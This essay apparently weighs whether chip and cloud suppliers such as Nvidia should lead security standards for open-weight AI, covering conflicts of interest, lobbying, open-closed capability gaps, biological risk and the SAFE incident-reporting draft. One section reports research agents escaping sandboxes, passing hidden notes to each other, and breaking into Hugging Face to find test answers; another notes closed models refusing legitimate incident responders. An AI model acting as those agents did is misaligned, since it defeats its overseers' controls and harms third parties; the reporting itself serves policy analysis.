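Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software to businesses, thinks the public debate focuses too much on models. Its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, points out that an AI agent also includes a harness, a sandbox (a closed-off space that limits what the agent can reach), data controls and the infrastructure underneath. Securing most of these is ordinary software engineering. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) similarly says that the harness determines how an agent behaves in practice. If they are right, a standard that covers only the model will miss many of the ways an agent can fail.

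Suppliers already have products at several of these levels. Nvidia makes chips and software for running models, as well as NOOA, an open-source research framework for building harnesses whose behaviour is easier to test and audit. A security feature in a widely used product could reach thousands of organisations that would not read a security standard.

However, supplying a product that a model runs on does not necessarily give a supplier influence over how securely people run it, since the same chip can run a well-protected system or a neglected one. The House committee found that much of American companies' use of Chinese models is hard to track, even though every one of those models runs on hardware that someone supplied.

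Compute suppliers can refuse to sell. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, reports that Huang said he would stop supplying a customer building unsafe AI, though he called the question hypothetical. Nvidia has also introduced a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous customers in the region are no longer cleared to buy. This is strong evidence that a chip designer can turn customers away, but it does not show that the designer knows what its remaining customers run.

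A survey of organisations that run open-weight models could measure how many use their suppliers' security features, and whether the ones using them have fewer break-ins. Any benefit would go mainly to those organisations, because an attacker who builds a harness can leave out the controls that a standard recommends.

### Suppliers can pay for shared tools

Suppose a scanner for malicious model files would cost $10 million to build and save each of 10,000 companies $5,000. The total saving would be $50 million, but no single company would pay for the scanner. If the companies split the cost evenly, each would pay only $1,000, yet every company would rather wait for the others to pay.

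Now suppose the scanner makes each company confident enough to spend $2,000 more on hardware. If $1,500 of that is profit, the supplier earns an extra $15 million and can pay the scanner's full cost itself. The argument depends on this gain being larger than the cost. At the same profit margin, it fails if the extra spending falls below about $1,330 per company.

Suppliers have paid for some useful work. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists NOOA, a Microsoft program that uses several models to find exploitable bugs, and the server maker HPE's contributions to a system for verifying the identity of AI agents. Nvidia also offers a free "safety recipe" for open models. In Nvidia's own test, the recipe modestly raised a model's security score, from 56% to 63%, without measurably reducing its accuracy. The score is the share of hostile prompts and other probes on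 which the model performs better than average.

Hugging Face developed the safe file format Safetensors and has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a widely used open-source tool for training models. Nvidia calls on governments and other companies to help fund shared datasets, attack simulators and evaluation tools. Its pledge of $250 million for safety research in Britain consists of computing time, according to Dina, and computing time cannot pay the salaries of engineers who maintain a tool for many years. The best test of suppliers' commitment will be whether they keep funding such tools when their revenue falls.

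Suppliers have less commercial reason to fund security work when the benefit goes to third parties. A service that warned hospitals about attacks using modified models might also cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm, but if it sold no extra hardware, a supplier would have no commercial reason to fund it.

Suppliers could also pay for a tool without deciding what a standard requires. The Linux Foundation describes itself as a "neutral home" where competitors can work on shared infrastructure. Suppliers could fund the work there while others shared control of it. But the foundation is not neutral about policy, because it signed the open letter and joined Nvidia's alliance.

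### Outside inspection finds hidden flaws

The signers argue that open-source software has shown transparency to be more secure than secrecy, and that the same should hold for models. The Linux Foundation says open source succeeded because anyone can inspect the code, find faults and repair them. It cites estimates that 76% to 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components.

Huxiu objects that the comparison fails because people can read source code line by line but cannot read billions of parameters that way. In its view, the signers have quietly replaced "readable" with "testable". The objection is good, but testing is still valuable. People who have the weights can run as many tests as they can afford, change the model and study its internal activity, much of which a closed model's customers cannot do.

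Testing can miss a great deal, though. Huang called the fear that Chinese models contain backdoors a "misconception", because users can download the models and customise their guardrails. Running a model on a disconnected machine prevents it from sending data back to its developer, but it would not reveal that someone had trained the model to write insecure code in response to a rare phrase.

Researchers could test the value of inspection by hiding the same flaw in several models. They would give some teams the weights and others only API access, then compare how often each group found the flaw. They would also need to measure how long a repair took to reach the copies in use.

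Inspection can protect third parties if it leads developers to build better safeguards into their next models. It does less to protect them from models already released, because attackers can keep using old copies and learn from published flaws. Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and Red Hat all emphasise a different benefit, citing Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in.

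This argument supports open weights more than supplier leadership, since a university, a security firm or a government institute could organise the inspection just as well. Suppliers' most distinctive contribution would be computing time, because testing a large model thoroughly takes many machines.

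## The case that compute suppliers have a conflict of interest

A company can fund useful security tools and still be the wrong one to decide what the rules require. Nvidia's critics point to its financial interest. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia's manifesto for openness "hits all the right notes", but that the company gains from having many customers too weak to design their own chips. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that companies running open models could in time become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on it.

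Both critics say that others besides Nvidia have interests at stake. Artzi says open models threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations, and that academics like himself favour openness because their research depends on it. He discloses a job at Google DeepMind and accepts several arguments for open models, including privacy and less concentrated power. Forlini thinks everyone who has spoken against a ban on Chinese open models has a business interest in preventing one, though some of their concern is probably genuine.

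### Conflict of interest and bad faith

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge a matter on other people's behalf and stand to gain from one of the answers. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its trial because her position creates a conflict, even if she would rule fairly. Bad faith, by contrast, is a matter of conduct, such as calling a model safe while hiding test results that show the opposite. Proving it requires evidence such as internal documents or a private position that contradicts the public one. Artzi and Forlini offer motives but no such evidence about Nvidia's work on open weights.

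A conflict of interest can distort a standard even if no one is dishonest. Regulatory capture is the process by which special interests come to steer the body meant to regulate them, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that this process "need not be a corrupt one". A company can fund people who already believe that openness makes AI safer and pass over people who believe the opposite. Everyone in the debate may be sincere, but the funded side will have more staff and computers.

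### Harm to strangers costs a supplier little

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private developer that weighs its profit from a release against only the share of the harm it bears. This share is the same quantity as the internalised share λ. The same calculation fits a chip maker, which profits from the extra chips it sells.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from the technical side. They are optimistic about research into safeguards for open-weight models but describe private actors' incentives to do it as "currently limited". Artzi adds that victims benefit from having a liable party to turn to. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face knew which company to approach. By Artzi's account, it asked OpenAI for $100 million in what looked like a gift to its platform. If a stranger attacks with a modified copy of a downloaded model,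 the victim may never learn who ran it.

Suppliers' defenders can answer that this calculation also leaves out most of a release's benefits. Commey's calculation of what is best for society includes the benefits to everyone, such as privacy, competition and local control. A supplier that bears little of other people's losses may also collect little of their gains, so a low λ does not prove that it will push for too much openness. This reply is weaker for chip makers than for most companies, because chip makers gain something whenever people run more AI.

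Legislators could also make suppliers bear more of the harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses making cloud providers, hosting platforms, commercial distributors and companies that fine-tune models liable for foreseeable harm when safety features are defective or missing. Because that list excludes chip designers, such a law would greatly weaken the conflict-of-interest objection to cloud providers but only slightly weaken it for chip designers.

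### A sponsor can choose what a standard is about

Whoever pays for a standard usually helps decide which questions it covers. Every project that Nvidia lists in its announcement of the Open Secure AI Alliance could succeed without anyone asking whether a particular model's weights should be public. A standard can end up without limits on release simply because nobody proposed any.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that big technology companies often promote standards that copy their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. Critics can spot a burdensome clause more easily than a missing requirement.

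A standard can cover the release of model weights if its writers choose to include it. The framework by Tse and colleagues uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that a model is approaching them. It recommends more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones. Z.AI helped write the framework, although it could lose business by following it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the most sensitive fields, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes.

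The best reply is that a narrow standard is often better. An engineer who can design a safe file format may not know whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. In its announcement, Nvidia also calls for "clear rules against malicious misuse" and rigorous evaluation, but it does not suggest that the alliance must write all the rules itself.

This division of labour works only if someone else takes on the question of whether to release a model's weights, which developers now decide alone. Leaving that question out would do the most damage if legislators took the alliance's work as proof that open weights were secure and saw no need to do more.

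### Nvidia favours open models but keeps its own software closed

In the July open letter, Nvidia and the other signers argued that open weights keep customers from becoming "locked into a single provider". They did not ask anyone to open the software that runs on AI chips. Nvidia keeps much of CUDA proprietary, so a hospital that can change models quickly may still find it expensive to change chips. The US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal complained about this kind of dependence in a letter to Nvidia about its deal with the chip start-up Groq, writing that Nvidia "effectively controls which companies can compete in AI".

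Nvidia favors openness in the parts of the industry where other companies make their money and keeps its own profitable software closed, as one would expect from a company that wants the products that complement its own to be cheap. This secrecy also affects security, because outsiders cannot inspect closed chip software in the way the signers want them to inspect models. If a standard relied on features of that software, customers would have to buy Nvidia's chips to comply.

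Inconsistency does not make Nvidia wrong about models. The company says the world needs both open and closed models, so it has never claimed that everything should be open. Warren and Blumenthal describe the market for inference chips as more competitive than the one for training chips, and most users of a downloaded model need only inference. The objection is also more about competition than harm to third parties, and a standard that worked equally well on any maker's hardware would answer most of it. The objection hardly applies to server makers and specialist clouds, which own little software of this kind.

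### Security work can double as lobbying

Nvidia launched the alliance on a Monday, three days after the open letter, which Axios described as doubling down. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to head off government limits on open weights, and The Next Web considers the alliance "aimed at Washington" too. Nvidia ends the announcement by urging policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warning against "blanket restrictions", so a company that joined to improve a file format also has its name on a political appeal.

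The appeal came as AI companies were spending more on politics. Lee (2026) reported in *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* that Nvidia had formed a federal political action committee, a fund for political donations, in August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

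That goes too far, since POGO also notes that some of these companies favour more oversight. Nvidia's opponents lobby too. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) found that Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the leading closed-model developers would gain most from a crackdown on open weights.

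Comparisons of companies' spending can miss what they do through trade groups. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association. The campaign concerned chip sales to China, so it is not evidence about open weights, but it suggests Nvidia has more influence than Stan's comparison implies.

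Still, lobbying is legal, and Nvidia made this appeal in public. A safe file format blocks hidden programs regardless of what its sponsors want from Congress. A better test of the alliance would be whether it published a finding that hurt its sponsors' political position, such as evidence that a popular open model helped attackers more than defenders. According to Forlini, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told those who criticised him for not signing the letter that wide access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His company sells closed models, so his view needs the same scrutiny as Huang's.

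### What a motive can show

Nvidia's profits have no bearing on whether defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Refuting the claim that they do requires evidence about attacks and defences. A company's motive matters when other people have to take its word for something.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 new models are dangerous. A supplier that profits from model releases approves all 900 safe models and 80 of the dangerous ones. About 8% of the models it approves are dangerous, only slightly less than the 10% among all new models. An evaluator with nothing to gain approves the same 900 safe models but only 10 dangerous ones, so about 1% of its approved models are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but approval from anyone who approves almost everything is weak evidence that a model is safe. A warning from the same supplier would be very strong evidence of danger,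 because the supplier would be acting against its own interest by issuing it.

Readers can adjust in this way only if they know about the interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. It argues that a policymaker who knew of the ties might have read the article's arguments very differently, though the criticism does not refute those arguments.

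Disclosing a conflict of interest is enough for an argument, which readers can examine and reject, but not for a decision that other people have to live with even if they are unconvinced. A conflict therefore matters most when outsiders cannot check the reasoning and nobody can reverse the result. The release of a powerful model often meets both conditions, while a file format meets neither because anyone can test it and users can switch to another.

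### Suppliers contribute, others decide

This supports an intermediate view, that suppliers should provide money, engineers and computing time while others set the rules, especially on release and misuse. Özcan and colleagues do not discuss suppliers, but they lean towards this view when they object to leaving release decisions to developers' own judgement.

For the arrangement to work, the rule-making body would need the power to take up subjects its sponsors would rather avoid, and funding they could not withdraw after an unwelcome decision. Nvidia could, for instance, commit five years of funding in advance and have no vote on release thresholds. Its engineers could still draft the technical parts of the standard, such as how to sign a file.

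Suppliers' technical knowledge also gives them influence. *Law Proofing the Future* considers regulatory capture especially likely where technology changes quickly and companies know far more than regulators. A body that depended on Nvidia's engineers to explain the risks might adopt the engineers' view of them. Outsiders have interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* names education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the groups that AI threatens economically and that might try to sway a central regulator.

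Some people might conclude that suppliers should stay out of standards altogether, because even their money buys influence, but Artzi and Forlini do not go that far. The three positions depend on different answers to five questions.

| Point in dispute | Suppliers should lead | Suppliers should stay out | Suppliers should contribute while others decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect of releasing weights | Defenders usually gain more than attackers | Attackers often gain more | It varies by model, so someone must judge each case |
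| Content of supplier-led standards | They cover the main ways that systems fail | They protect customers and neglect everyone else | They are useful on deployment and weak on release |
| Suppliers' means to act | Their products reach most users | They cannot stop misuse, or will not | Clouds can do a fair amount, chip designers less |
| Historical record | Chip makers have improved shared software | They have put sales first | They have done both, depending on outside pressure |
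| Quality of the alternatives | Developers are biased and governments slow | Almost any other body would do better | Others can decide well with suppliers' technical help |

If releasing weights almost always helped defenders more than attackers, suppliers' conflict of interest would rarely hurt anyone, because a standard that never limited release would do little harm. If some releases could do great harm, it would matter much more how well the alternative standard-setters would decide, because a poorly informed regulator or a developer protecting its own product might do no better than Nvidia.

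## Whether releasing weights makes other people safer or less safe

Whatever its motives, a compute supplier that pushes for more releases makes other people safer if released weights help defenders prevent more harm than they help attackers cause, and less safe if releases raise total harm.

The effect of releasing a model's weights on safety depends on what attackers and defenders could have done with closed models. The release adds no harm if an attacker would have carried out the same attack with a closed model, and it adds no protection if a closed model would have served a defender equally well. Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face because the defenders tried closed models first and could not use them.

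### The attack on Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they escaped. The models did their exercises in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. In May, agents running on these models began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and on 26 May one agent got Artifactory to send requests to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the people who handled a later outage did not grasp what it meant. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

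One of those tests, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. The company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. By 8 July agents had regained internet access, and some stuck on their tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere.

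On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Over the following weekend, agents used previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run commands on its servers. They collected more credentials and spread through several groups of machines. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR counted about 700 agents that took part over six days. Some other agents saw what was happening and declined to join.

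Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says staff first tried to use leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The model providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own servers. With its help they reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

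OpenAI still did not know that its own models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which led OpenAI to realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

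### What one incident can show

The incident shows that an open-weight model can help a defender when closed models refuse, and the faster response probably protected people well beyond the company. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, so some of the restrictions being discussed in Washington could have kept an American defender from using it.

One success doesn't show how often open-weight models help defenders, or whether they help attackers more often. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, with its own servers and staff who work with AI models every day. A small hospital that downloaded GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack would struggle to do the same. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, so its account deserves the same scrutiny as Nvidia's, although Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

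Closed-model developers could also fix the refusals without releasing any weights. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argues that the real problem was the lack of a verified route for incident responders. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models' cyber abilities, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack, according to its first account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). If most organisations could get such access in advance, the case would be much weaker evidence for open weights, though they would still have to send their attack logs to an outside company.

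The attackers in this case were closed models, which suggests that keeping weights private is not enough to keep people safe. But OpenAI had controls it could have used. It later found that the instructions and harness from its public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. A criminal who runs downloaded weights can leave out all of these controls. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

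### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders get a head start when a closed model is released before an equally capable open one. They can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same ability without the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this head start with two tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The first had 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging from non-expert to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second used simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that had the most similar results, then compared their release dates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7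 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison with a newer model and a combined index of cyber ability.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's separate tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's separate tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 |
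| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 |

The gap is therefore about half a year. It was narrower in the summer of 2026 than in 2025, but the newest figure does not show that it is still shrinking. The simulated networks had no staff or software trying to stop the attack, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

An open model can also lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models overall, but it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

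Half a year can matter a great deal when closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, never solved it. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one could match the Astra models by about the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its earlier results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

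### What attackers are doing with open models

For much of 2026, fears of AI-assisted attacks exceeded the evidence of them. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but as of 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) found no comparable rise in attacks. In the article, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that attacks will probably increase because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

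Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that attackers are combining harnesses that security professionals built to test their clients' defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such a harness searches exhaustively, learns from each failure and costs little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

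The NCSC's account is the best official evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it does not show how much harm releasing them caused. It mentions open models alongside resold access to closed ones and does not say how many attacks involved each. If resellers could have supplied all the attackers with closed models, the attackers would have managed nearly as well without open weights. Closed models have been enough for some attackers. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. It argues that, as of mid-2026, open-weight models sped up the work of expert attackers but could not yet run a whole campaign alone.

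Open models have a price advantage. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either of two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker may accept that when about seventy attempts cost the same as one with Opus. Nobody can cut off a downloaded model either, whereas a provider can close a reseller's accounts once it finds them.

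The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This fits its earlier forecast that, by 2027, AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The harm from open models therefore depends heavily on how many organisations keep their security up to date.

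### When defenders gain more than attackers

Whether a release makes an organisation safer can depend on whether it uses the model to repair its own weaknesses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month to break into organisations and 10% succeed, causing 100 break-ins. A new open-weight model then makes attacks cheaper, and attempts rise to 1,500, spread evenly across organisations. The attackers' success rate falls to 4% against organisations that use the model to find and repair their weaknesses, and stays at 10% against the others.

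| Organisations that use the model for defence | Break-ins among them | Break-ins among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 30% | 18 | 105 | 123 |
| 70% | 42 | 45 | 87 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The release lowers the total number of break-ins only if more than about 56% of organisations use the model for defence. Even if 70% do, break-ins at the organisations that do nothing rise from 30 to 45. A chip maker could then truthfully announce that open models had reduced cybercrime, even though small clinics and town councils were worse off.

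The result also depends on what people would have used instead. If the same 70% could have protected themselves equally well with a closed model, there would have been 58 break-ins without the release, so the release adds 29. If criminals would have made 1,500 attempts anyway through resold access, the release adds no attacks, and any use of the model for defence is a gain. Supporters and critics of open weights often disagree because they assume different alternatives. Nobody has published good figures for either side.

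When weights are released, compute suppliers can make other people safer by funding free tools that help more organisations find and fix their security weaknesses, provided the tools also reach organisations that are not yet customers.

### Safeguards that outlast a release

The balance would improve if developers could build safeguards that users cannot remove, but current ones do not come close. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on recent open-weight models were hardly an obstacle. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. They discuss two ideas for sturdier protection: tamper-resistant designs and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers have criticised both for damaging useful abilities or failing against determined users, though Özcan and colleagues think it is too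 early to give up on them.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. Earlier safeguards had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

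The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who would not know what to search for. The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot places in the three-trillion-parameter class, is more than 400 times larger, and a larger model may be able to infer more of what was left out of its training data. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot be applied to models that are already public.

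Cyber ability is harder to remove than biological knowledge because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities ahead of the planned release of its weights. The change may make the model less useful to criminals, but it could also make it worse at the job GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, reading and explaining thousands of real attack commands. A fair test would measure both abilities before and after the change, and again after outsiders tried to restore what Moonshot removed.

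### Why biology is different

Software defenders have a great advantage because a single repair can protect millions of machines within days. This often takes longer because hospitals run old equipment and overworked staff put off updates. But a model that finds a flaw gives defenders something to fix.

Protecting people against a new disease takes much longer than sending out a software update. Western countries authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and that was exceptionally fast. A model might help a defender design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of others. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and an infectious disease spreads to people who had no say in how well anyone prepared. A half-year head start therefore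 helps defenders much less when the defence takes longer than that to build.

Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a text file does not supply. Özcan and colleagues therefore recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, because a company can still stop someone at that stage who already has the model. They also cite a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the UK, that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with biological experiments. There is less evidence about biological misuse than about hacking, where investigators can study actual attacks. AISI's figures for the gap between open and closed models cover only cyber ability, so they do not show how long defenders would have in biology.

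Weak evidence is a poor reason to release a model when a mistake could kill a great many people and the release cannot be reversed. In cybersecurity, a supplier that favours release may well be right about many models, especially those no more capable than what attackers already have. Favouring release is probably wrong for a model that gives real help with biological weapons, and the supplier's profit from selling more chips does not help it tell the two cases apart.

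Suppliers might nevertheless accept a standard on biology more readily than one on hacking. Very few customers buy chips to run a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. If filtering out that knowledge lost a supplier 2 in sales and prevented 100 of expected harm to others, the supplier would have reason to support the filter if it internalised only 2% of that harm, compared with 25% in the earlier example of withholding a whole model. Removing the ability to hack would lose far more sales, because hacking is so close to the programming ability that customers pay for.

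## What supplier-led standards cover and what they leave out

Suppliers' work on standards has hardly addressed biology so far. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, an August 2026 account of contributions to the Open Secure AI Alliance, mentions biology only in connection with BioNeMo, a family of life-science models that Nvidia releases with their weights, datasets and training techniques. This does not suggest that BioNeMo is dangerous. But the alliance is the most prominent attempt by a compute supplier to organise security standards for open AI, and its drafts and tools show which risks its members have chosen to work on.

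### Who belongs to the alliance

Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Eight days later it had more than 120 members. Many, such as Okta and CrowdStrike, sell software or security products. Members that sell chips, servers or computing time include Nvidia, Intel, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Amazon, Microsoft and Crusoe. Although suppliers are a minority of members, the alliance is supplier-led because Nvidia, a chip designer, founded it and chose its first projects.

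Nvidia's list of alliance partners does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or AMD. It also lacks the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. Nvidia nevertheless cited Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in its launch announcement as proof that defenders need open models. Some members, including Mistral, Cohere, SpaceXAI and Nvidia itself, do release open-weight models. But many of the companies that decide whether to publish the most capable weights are outside the alliance, and a voluntary standard is unlikely to change what they do.

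According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he stayed out of the alliance because he was concerned that people would turn open-weight models into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers need to take part and that the industry needs rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. The alliance has proposed neither mandatory testing nor liability rules.

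### Who runs it

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, was a partner from the start. Nvidia based the alliance's plans partly on two of the foundation's existing efforts, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Akrites. OpenSSF works on the security of open-source software generally. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, has a shared team that responds to security incidents and a single process for privately reporting flaws in open-source software, so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them.

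On 2 September, about five weeks after its launch, the alliance became a Linux Foundation project. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation aims to make it easier for vendors and industries to work together. A competitor such as AMD may find it easier to contribute engineers to a project that Nvidia no longer owns.

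The move's effect on the alliance's independence depends on details such as who pays for staff and who can veto a draft. The alliance invites members to contribute tools, models and research, but its home page doesn't list a budget, fees or voting rules. Many Linux Foundation projects reserve governing board seats for the companies that pay the most, so the largest sponsors can keep a good deal of influence after a change of host. The move also doesn't balance the alliance's political views, since the foundation shares Nvidia's position on open weights.

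Nvidia's influence could also grow through its planned purchase of Hugging Face. Both were among the five companies named as drafters of the alliance's first proposed scheme, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key point in the distribution of AI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

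The alliance has shown no public sign of finishing a standard since moving to the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF has been more productive. In November it published a guide to finding and fixing software flaws with AI and announced that it had joined MOSAIC, a group that coordinates AI security standards, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* (2026). But OpenSSF is older than the alliance and has its own members, so its output is weak evidence of how well the alliance works.

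### How SAFE would work

The alliance's most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for sharing information about security incidents involving AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft on 4 August and invited public comments.

The scheme covers three main kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026): an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that it has no permission to do so. Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an event even if the agent, or the people running it, believed the target was only a simulation.

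A member that had an incident would preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used. The member would then meet a series of deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warns the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if someone may have gained access to their data |
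| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account of the facts, unless legal, security or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Reports on its repairs |

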